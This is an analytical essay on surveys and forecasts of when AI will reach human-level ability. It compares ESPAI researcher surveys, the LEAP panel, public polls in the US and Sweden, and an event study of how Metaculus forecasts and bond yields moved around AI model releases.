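The FAOL date is much less stable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress in AI, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and a date more than a century away shifts by decades when the probabilities change a little. I would trust the overall change from 2016 to 2023 more than either of these shifts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 was 100 years until an even chance of FAOL, and the comparable answer in 2023 was 70 years. That moves the date 23 years earlier, from 2116 to 2093, which is close to the change in the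 pooled date over the same period.

Dates in the 2040s had also appeared before 2023. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) described an earlier poll whose respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That poll surveyed different people, and its definition of HLMI only required doing most human jobs as well as a typical person, so the later date in ESPAI's first round doesn't show that researchers had grown more cautious.

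AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one forecast did not move earlier. Todd reports a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, compared with a pooled estimate of 2050 in the 2023 survey. The two figures may come from different calculations, so the four-year delay may not be real, but there is no sign of the large move toward earlier dates that HLMI had shown a year before. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in the same month the survey came out.

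By then the survey's answers were 21 months old and predated every model released in 2025.

### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

In every round for which the table gives dates, the forecast date for FAOL was at least 69 years later than the one for HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so something in the questions must have produced the gap, rather than more cautious people getting the one about occupations.

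Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the two milestones are the same, disruption would have to prevent automation in about 14 cases out of 15, and few researchers can have thought disruption was that likely.

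Another suggestion is that the word "occupations" made respondents think of physical work. Grace and colleagues had asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56 and management 49. If respondents had mainly been picturing manual work, they would probably have named electricians and plumbers more often. However, "AI researcher" was one of the four example jobs they had just considered, which may have made them think of computing.

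The preliminary questions about particular jobs are a more plausible cause. "Every task" is abstract, so a respondent can answer from a general feeling about how fast AI is moving. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and then picked the last profession to be automated has a specific obstacle in mind. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

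The earlier date, for HLMI, gets nearly all the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He would rather combine the two questions, which gives 2073. One objection is that this date belongs to neither group of respondents. He replies that Grace and colleagues already blend two formats whose results differ by a factor of two, so anyone who objects to blending should also object to 2047. That seems right, but it is an argument against quoting any single year. Adamczewski himself would prefer people to say that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

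### The 13-year shift

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys may reflect OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4, but it may also reflect a wider sample. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and added four more venues in 2023.

The wider sample does not seem to explain the 13-year shift. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to everyone else. The biggest demographic difference they report is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even going from a sample with none of these researchers to one made up entirely of them would shift the forecast by less than 13 years. The mix of formats doesn't explain the shift either, since the half of the 2023 sample that gave later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years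 for both halves combined in 2022.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but the 13-year shift in the 50% date makes the change in opinion sound bigger than it was. Linear interpolation between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives about a one-in-three chance of HLMI by 2047. In the 2023 survey, the chance by that year was one in two.

What changed their minds is less clear. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so they could not have moved 13 years closer, as HLMI did, but the difference remains when the shifts are compared proportionally. After an average shift, a task that was ten years off in 2022 would have been about eight years off in late 2023, or a fifth closer, while HLMI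 came more than a third closer.

This could be a sensible response to GPT-4. A single model that writes code, passes exams and drafts letters is a reason to think that AI will match the last human skills soon after the first, even for someone whose forecast for each particular skill has hardly changed. It could also reflect excitement, which has more room to affect answers to a vague question about machines doing everything than to one about folding laundry. But the median answer to another big question didn't change, which counts against this second explanation. In all three rounds, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI.

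ESPAI cannot settle this, because it is a repeated cross-section, with a new sample from the same kind of population in each round. The same people might have revised their forecasts, or researchers impressed by ChatGPT might have entered the field and published their first papers, or become keener to answer surveys about AI. The check on NeurIPS and ICML authors rules out an effect of the added venues but not a change in who publishes at those two conferences. With only two readings, fourteen months apart, ESPAI also cannot separate the effects of the new models, the benchmark results, the open letters about AI risk and the press coverage, which all fall in that interval.

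### LEAP and the meaning of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly addresses this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The experts' AGI date of 2050 comes from the eighth survey, or wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

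A single announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI in two ways, and it is not entirely clear which one the date refers to. The main text compares the system with a 90th-percentile professional and limits its cost. A footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost. Meeting the footnote's standard would presumably take longer.

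The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. On the separate question about "rapid" progress, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report after critics objected that it had presented a predicted share of panelists as a probability. In the new wording, quoted in an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030.

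The condition "before 2100" makes the median earlier because it excludes every future in which agreement comes later or never. To include those futures, let *p* be the chance of agreement before 2100, and let *F*(*t*) be the chance that it has come by year *t*, assuming it comes before 2100. The overall chance of agreement by year *t* is then *p* × *F*(*t*). The median without the condition is the year in which this product reaches 50%, which is when *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5 ÷ *p*.

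For the experts, 0.5 ÷ 0.8 is 62.5%, which their conditional forecast reaches at about 2057, midway between its median of 2050 and its upper quartile of 2065. The same conditional forecast can go with very different ordinary medians:

| Chance before 2100 | Point needed on the conditional curve | Ordinary median |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 80% | 62.5% | about 2057 |
| 67% | 75% | 2065 |
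| 50% | 100% | 2100 |
| Less than 50% | none | after 2100, or never |

Two panelists could both answer "2050" even if one is certain that AGI will arrive this century and the other thinks the chance is no better than 50%.

ESPAI's HLMI date of 2047 assumes only that science continues without major disruption, so the comparable LEAP date is 2057, not 2050. It is strange that LEAP's date is ten years later, since its AGI doesn't have to do any physical work and its panelists had seen two and a half more years of progress. This may be partly because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, and partly because panelists allowed for a delay before their colleagues agreed that AGI had arrived. However, LEAP's date is almost sixty years earlier than ESPAI's date for FAOL.

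LEAP's experts were less cautious in forecasting the time horizon, a measure of AI ability by the evaluation organization METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups expected about twenty years to pass between this milestone and an AI that most of the panel would call AGI. That gap is a large part of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which expects AI that can do AI research to bring the later milestones quickly.

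On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, twice the best figure when the survey began. Only some panelists could have taken this result into account, so even a single wave does not capture opinion at a single moment.

### What the same people said nine months later

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked where AI's impact would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("century"), agriculture at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("epoch"). LEAP repeated the question in wave 8. Among people who answered both times, the mean expected level changed as follows.

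| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts and superforecasters here are 264 people who completed both waves, so newcomers cannot have caused the rise. Following the same people also shows individual changes that a cross-section would have missed. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. The average rise was small because much larger individual movements in both directions mostly canceled out. Some of those movements must be noise, since a person who spreads probability over ten levels could easily give a different forecast nine months later without having learned anything.

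The same change looks larger in another LEAP statistic. The share of matched experts who thought "technology of the century" the single most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But an expert who moves from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to 33% and 34% has changed their most likely level while hardly changing their view, so the averages are a better guide to how far opinion moved.

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. This is consistent with superforecasters responding to evidence, because people who had expected less from AI should have been more surprised by what it could do by spring. The public's response is harder to explain. The public had started with the lowest expectations and had seen nine months of headlines about AI, yet its average barely changed. If coverage alone raised expectations, the average should have moved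 more. If capabilities alone raised them, the public must have noticed few of the improvements that the other groups noticed.

Panels have weaknesses that fresh samples avoid. People who answer questions about AI every month have more reason than most to keep up with it, and those who lose interest drop out of the matched comparison. The nine-month change also concerns AI's impact, so it cannot be converted into a number of years by which AGI seems closer. The comparison has only two readings, so it would not show a burst of excitement that began in the autumn and faded by the spring.

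## Surveys of the general public

Members of the public in LEAP expect less from AI than its experts do. In the late 2010s, by contrast, ordinary Americans expected human-level AI to arrive decades sooner than researchers did. The two groups' views may have reversed since then, but pollsters have also changed their questions, which could explain some of the difference.

### Dates from before ChatGPT

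*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a survey report published in January 2019, contains one of the earliest recorded forecasts by the general public. The survey told 2,000 American adults that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist when machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person at each task. It then asked them how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The survey team pooled the answers using the method ESPAI had applied to AI researchers' answers in 2016, and found that the public gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

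ESPAI defines HLMI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the public was estimating the date of an easier milestone. The survey team doubted that this mattered much, because a 35-year gap seemed too large for a definition to explain and a 2017 pilot using what the team called the researchers' definition had given similar results. Neither reason is strong. In 2016, the researchers' own dates differed by 77 years between two nearly equivalent wordings. The pilot's wording described computers operating "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much easier standard to meet than ESPAI's.

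The answer format is less likely to explain the gap between the public and researchers. Researchers give much later dates when they estimate the chance of arrival within a given number of years than when they name a year. The public survey used only the first format, so if the format affected the public in the same way, it made their dates later and narrowed the gap.

A bigger worry is that many respondents may have had no view. The middle half of the answers for 2028 ranged from 30% to 70%, as one might expect if people who don't know choose answers near the middle of the scale. Pooling such answers puts the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving close to the first year the questionnaire asks about, whichever year that is. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave almost the same figure for 2028 (50%) as respondents overall. They differed clearly only for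 2068, for which their median was 73%, compared with 88% for all respondents.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked experts and lay people the same question at the same time. He asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents chose from six years between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" or "never". The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among 200 AI researchers, 2065 among 101 robotics researchers and 2039 among 548 lay people.

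The lay people in Walsh's survey were readers of the news site *The Conversation*, and 85% had a degree. They found the survey through a link in an article about a program that beat professional poker players and how many jobs machines might take. People who have just read that article and then volunteer for a survey on automation probably expect more from AI than most people do.

The gap also depends on which experts the public is compared with. Müller and Bostrom had used the same definition a few years earlier, and their respondents gave 2040. The largest group of those respondents had attended a conference on AGI. Walsh's readers gave a date 22 years earlier than researchers from the main AI conferences did, but only one year earlier than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

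Walsh's results are weak evidence against the idea that researchers date the automation of occupations much later than the automation of tasks because thinking about particular jobs pushes their dates back. His respondents sorted up to 70 occupations by their risk of automation before giving a date, yet the AI researchers among them gave 2061, the same as the first ESPAI's date for HLMI and 77 years before its date for FAOL. The evidence is weak because Walsh asked about "most professions" at a typical person's level, which is an easier target than every occupation.

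### Polls since ChatGPT

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports very early estimates from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 to guess how many years away several milestones were. Respondents could enter a number, or answer that the milestone had already happened or never would. Excluding "never" answers, the median was five years for human-level AI, five for superintelligence and two for AGI.

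AGI arriving three years before human-level AI makes little sense. The survey explained "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but not AGI, so many respondents were presumably guessing at what the term meant as well as when AGI would arrive.

Swedes answered very differently a year later. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. Only those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

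| AI performs all jobs as well as humans | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% |
| Never | 71.6% |

The median answer among Swedes is "never". If the people who said "never" are excluded, as Anthis and colleagues did, the median is just under 11 years away, in about 2035.

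More Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do every job (28%), probably because the phrase "all types of jobs" made some respondents more skeptical. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their wording resembles ESPAI's question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which also makes researchers more skeptical.

In 2025 the polling firm Public First asked Americans about AGI by name. Its report, *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), says that just over 21% expected someone to build it before the end of the decade. The gap between this figure and the 54% chance by 2028 from the 2019 survey doesn't show that Americans have become more cautious, because the 21% is a share of people while the 54% is a probability. If every American gave AGI a 40% chance by 2030, a poll might find nobody who "expected" it by then.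 The other 79% didn't necessarily expect a later date either, since some may have thought AGI would never come or had no idea.

The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development in 2023, published a more detailed poll in the autumn of 2025. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 American adults answered between 29 September and 5 October. They dated two milestones:

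- "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals by itself and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a multi-year business plan.
- "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Americans were asked when expert-level AI and superhuman AI would arrive. For each, they could choose "already exists", one of five periods from "1–2 years" to "more than 20 years", "never" or "not sure". Strong majorities thought both would arrive, but there was little agreement on when, and they expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. Very few said "never", far fewer than in the Swedish survey. One likely reason is that the Swedes had to decide whether the AI they were asked about would ever arrive before they saw any periods, whereas the Americans had just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta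 were working on expert-level AI.

The descriptions did not fully determine respondents' answers, though. Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, but few respondents believed it would be quick.

### Whether the public and the experts have changed places

The most recent poll on timing is LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute gave AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, but both groups and the public predicted when AI would reach a software milestone on METR's time horizon benchmark. The public gave a later date than the experts, whereas in Walsh's survey the public's dates were earlier than the experts'.

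| Survey | Milestone | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, early 2017 | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2039 | 2061 (AI researchers) |
| Published in 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2026 | 2061 (ESPAI's stricter HLMI) |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 |

Nobody has asked the public the same question before and after the apparent reversal. The experts' date for HLMI in ESPAI was also 14 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016, which would have narrowed the gap between experts and the public even if public opinion had not changed.

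LEAP's milestone is also much less familiar than "human-level AI", and the public's answers suggest that many people were unsure how to think about it. The public, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts for the time horizon at the end of 2026, at 3, 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively. The public therefore expected the figure to double in about eight months, from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Yet the public's median date for reaching 8 hours, less than one and a half further doublings, was over a decade away. The two medians may come from different people, but such a sudden slowdown is hard to explain as a considered forecast. A vague feeling that such things take "ten years or so" would produce much the same answer.

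Unfamiliarity with one benchmark can't fully explain why the public's forecasts differ from the experts'. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares the two groups across 68 LEAP forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the public agreed with the experts in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. One exception was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, which the public thought more likely than the experts did.

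In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent from the general public expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, as did the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher and skilled forecaster.

Pollsters who leave out a "not sure" option can also get dates from people who don't firmly believe the event is possible. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues asked Americans how many years it would be until AI was sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Only 10% answered "never", so about 90% either gave a number or thought sentient AI already existed. When the same survey asked whether AI could ever be sentient and let people say they weren't sure, only 38% said it could, 24% said it couldn't and 38% were unsure.

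Surveys on a related question, when AI will become sentient, show how much the public's dates can vary. In 2023 the median guess was five years, or 2028. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which members of the public gave an even chance of AI having subjective experience by 2050. The two ideas are close, but the dates are 22 years apart, as large a gap as Walsh found between experts and lay readers. AI researchers in the 2024 survey also gave 2050. The two answer formats that produce very different dates among ESPAI's researchers made no significant difference in that survey.

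Small changes in a question's format can greatly change the probabilities people give. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a 2023 survey asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number, with examples such as being struck by lightning.

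Another possible explanation is that people have learned more about AI. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. People who use a chatbot every week see its mistakes, so they might expect human-level AI later than people who know AI mainly from films.

There is only patchy evidence that better-informed people give later dates than others in the same poll. In the 2019 survey, people with technical degrees were somewhat more cautious. In Sweden, self-rated knowledge of AI was weakly associated with later dates for superintelligence, but had no relationship with the date for human-level machines. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and found that 86% of high scorers thought companies would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. That question didn't ask for a date, but the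 result gives little sign that knowledge makes people doubtful.

Question wording explains more of the apparent reversal than any change in opinion demonstrable from the polls. LEAP gives good evidence that its public panel now expects slower progress than experts do on most specific measures. It is unknown whether Americans as a whole expect AGI later than they did in 2019.

### Liking AI less does not mean expecting it later

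Pollsters ask about attitudes to AI far more often than they ask when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Gallup and Bentley University have run one of the longer American series of polls on these attitudes since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

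People can turn against a technology because it disappoints them or because it works too well. Disappointment with AI should lead them to expect artificial general intelligence later, while concern that AI works too well should lead them to expect it sooner, so negative opinion of AI does not by itself show that the public has lost faith in its progress.

Answers to Gallup's other questions point toward the second reason. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven points, and the share fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years rose from 73% to 79% in the last year. Most people still rated AI below humans on the tasks in both surveys. But their opinion of its abilities had improved, while their overall view of its harms was almost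 back where it started.

The Swedish survey distinguishes attitudes toward AI from expectations about timing more directly. People with higher education had about two and a half times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the skeptical one, but education had no significant relationship with when people expected any of six developments. The timing comparisons include only respondents who gave a date. For human-level machines, that was fewer than 300 people, so the comparison could miss a small effect.

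Polls on the speed of AI development measure how the pace compares with what people want, but they are easy to mistake for polls on when people expect AGI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2070 can still answer "too fast" because of job losses today.

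Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the pace of AI development but hardly differed on whether expert-level AI was coming. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In Bryson Gillette's poll a year earlier, 73% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought companies would develop expert-level AI.

Whether AI has moved faster than people expected is the only survey question about its pace that comes close to measuring a revised forecast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans said it had in March 2026. People surprised in this way ought to expect AGI sooner than they did before, but the question doesn't measure what they had expected or how much they would now revise it.

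Answer options affect the attitude polls as well. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so it counted almost nobody as unsure. The "too fast" share was nearly the same in both polls, but the combined share for "about right" and "too slow" was 14 points higher in AP-NORC's. Much of that difference probably comes from people who would have told Pew they weren't sure, so it need not reflect much change of opinion between February and October.

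### Too few readings to catch a single launch

No series of public polls includes a question about AGI dates often enough to detect a response to a single announcement. AIMS included questions about sentient AI in 2021 and 2023, but the wording changed, and its AGI question appeared only in the 2023 supplement. LEAP runs monthly surveys, but on different topics. Public First publishes its American reports about once a year. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) followed up a 2023 study, and the 21% figure appeared in the next edition.

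Ipsos asks people in around 30 countries whether AI products will profoundly change daily life within three to five years, which is the nearest thing to a long-running series on timing. Stanford HAI reports that 60% agreed in 2022, 66% in both 2023 and 2024, and 67% in 2025. The only sizeable rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rise is consistent with a response to the launch, but other AI developments in that period could also explain it, and Ipsos changed the set of countries over time.

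Even polls taken just before and just after a launch would miss a modest change in opinion. Suppose two separate polls of 1,000 people ask whether AGI will arrive by 2030, and 21% say yes in the first. About 25% would have to say yes in the second for the difference to be larger than chance alone commonly produces. Weighting the samples to match the population would usually raise that threshold.

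YouGov (2026) comes closest to polling often enough to show how opinion responds to news about AI capabilities, with two polls in May that began less than three weeks apart. YouGov asked similar but not identical questions in the two polls about whether AI was advancing too quickly, and neither question asked for a date.

If an AI model is launched during a survey, pollsters could also compare the people who answered before the launch with those who answered after it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of about 1,300 American adults, each collected over about a month, so a launch in the middle of a wave would leave several hundred respondents on either side. The analysis would have to allow for possible differences between people who answer promptly and those who need reminders. This problem would have been severe in Sweden, where the late respondents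 included people who received a paper form after ignoring several requests to answer online. Annenberg's respondents were at least all members of the same online panel, but its core questions are about attitudes to AI, not when AGI will arrive.

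## What happens to forecasts when a model is released

Unlike polls, Metaculus and the bond market provide daily data for the weeks around each AI model's release. Economists analyze such data with an event study, which compares how a series behaves around a set of dated events with how it behaves at other times.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses model releases to study whether investors take seriously the idea that AI could transform the economy or endanger humanity. The July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models all came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the companies that appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers.

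### How an event study works

An event study of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose the events without looking at how the series moved around them.
2. Set a window on either side. Andrews and Farboodi used 15 trading days in some tests and 30 in others, which is about three or six weeks.
3. Measure the typical change from the start of the window to the end.
4. Do the same for randomly chosen dates. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 random sets, each with as many dates in each calendar year as the real list. If only 2% of the random sets produce a change as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

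The random dates matter because inflation reports, central bank meetings and wars also move bond yields. Over three years, some of that news will by chance arrive in the same week as a chatbot's release.

Leaks are one reason to start the window before the release. METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and the odds on a Polymarket contract about GPT-5's release date began to rise four days ahead. If investors or forecasters already know what is coming, a window that opens on launch day will miss most of their reaction. A longer window catches more of the leaks but also more unrelated news.

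Long windows also overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800, so a typical day falls in more than two windows. For example, 26 February 2025 was two trading days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one before the release of GPT-4.5. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on such a day as the sum of a typical "two days after" effect and a typical "one day before" effect, and estimate each effect using all the days together. This works well only if every release has roughly the same effect on roughly the same schedule, which they acknowledge is doubtful.

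With 30 events, one unusual event can also distort the average. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when bond yields were swinging for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated their analysis leaving out each release in turn, then every possible pair and trio. The direction of their main result never changed, but the result was no longer statistically significant when some pairs and trios were left out.

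Companies may time their launches in response to one another, and random dates wouldn't reproduce that pattern. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test, which keeps the real release dates and shifts the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test assumes less about the releases, but it needs so much data after the last one that they had to leave out every release after 7 July 2025.

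### How AGI forecasts moved

Between three weeks before and three weeks after each release, the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. A fair coin would come up heads at least 17 times in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so these counts don't show that new models reliably move the forecast earlier.

Nearly every model on the list was better than the one it replaced, but forecasters already expect models to improve. A release should bring the date forward only if the model is better than they expected or comes sooner, and should push the date back if the model falls short.

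The passage of time also tilts the count toward "later", because forecasters have to rule out dates that have passed. If this alone delayed the median by about a year and a half between February and October 2025, it added roughly three months in every six-week window. A model release that gave forecasters no new information would then have seemed to make them expect AGI later.

Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, and fewer than a dozen trading days that year were more than 15 trading days from the nearest release. The median forecast moved later by three and a half years between February and October 2025, so nearly all of that shift happened within three weeks of a release.

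Several of the 13 releases around which the median forecast moved later were therefore probably among the seven between March and September: Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart and their windows share 29 of 31 days, so the median changed by almost the same amount around both. A later forecast around a release doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters found that model disappointing.

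Andrews and Farboodi analyze only the direction or rank of these shifts, but they report the sizes of shifts on another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040.

| Chance of human-level AI before 2040 | General AI date moved earlier (17 releases) | General AI date moved later (13 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 7 | 3 |
| Fell | 1 | 1 |
| Did not change | 9 | 9 |
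| Average change | +1.3 points | +0.5 points |

Even the releases that look like bad news on one question look like slightly good news on the other. But the averages are of little use for judging recent models, because nearly all the movement in the table comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. By the autumn of 2023 the chance was consistently above 95%, so it had hardly any room to rise.

None of this establishes that AGI forecasts move more around releases than at other times. Andrews and Farboodi compare bond yields around releases with yields around random dates, but they use the Metaculus median only to sort and rank the releases. Someone could make the same comparison for forecasts in the early part of the period, when launches were months apart, but 2025 would offer almost no quiet days to compare with. Even a clear spike could mean either that forecasters changed their minds or that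 different people were forecasting, because a famous launch may change who takes part and Metaculus gives the newest forecasts most of the weight.

### Whether bond investors saw the same news

Bond yields offer a check on the forecasts, because most bond investors have presumably never looked at Metaculus and they lose money when they are wrong. If yields and the forecast date of AGI changed together after each model release, investors and forecasters would seem to be learning the same thing from it, or at least reacting to the same excitement.

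A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid. When investors want a bond more, they bid up its price and its yield falls. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on US government bonds fell around AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities. Yields began to fall two or three weeks before a release and were still lower six weeks after it.

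The decline came mostly around the 17 releases for which the forecast AGI date moved earlier. The table gives the probability of a change at least as extreme if releases had no effect. This probability is based on a comparison with random dates and adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
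| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 0.7% | 4% |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 98% | 74% |

A clear result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, because the smaller group may just be noisier. For a more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the AGI date moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the rankings. For 20-year bonds, the correlation was 0.59 over the shorter window, which is strong for data of this kind. Over the longer window it dropped to 0.17, which could easily be chance. The extra weeks may only have added noise, but a relationship that depends this much on the window needs to be confirmed with new releases.

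Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether AI companies happen to launch models when yields tend to fall anyway. They drew their random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, government bond auctions or big technology conferences. The fall around "good news" releases was still unusually large for long-term bonds. It also remained when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news.

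Share prices make the result harder to believe. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia, whose chips several of the leading AI companies depend on, showed a lasting move around either group of releases. If investors learn something important about AI from a new model, Nvidia's share price should be among the first to react. Andrews and Farboodi prefer bonds because a share price depends on both expected profits and the interest rate used to value them, and changes in the two can offset each other. That could explain the lack of a lasting move in Nvidia's shares, but it would be quite a coincidence if the two effects cancelled so closely.

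### Why falling yields are a puzzle

Economic theory predicts that bond yields should move the other way. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that anyone who expects AI to bring great abundance or human extinction has less reason to save. People who expect to become rich would rather spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die have no use for savings. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest.

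A standard formula called the Ramsey rule makes this precise:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, *g* is the expected growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone became certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real rate would rise to 31%.

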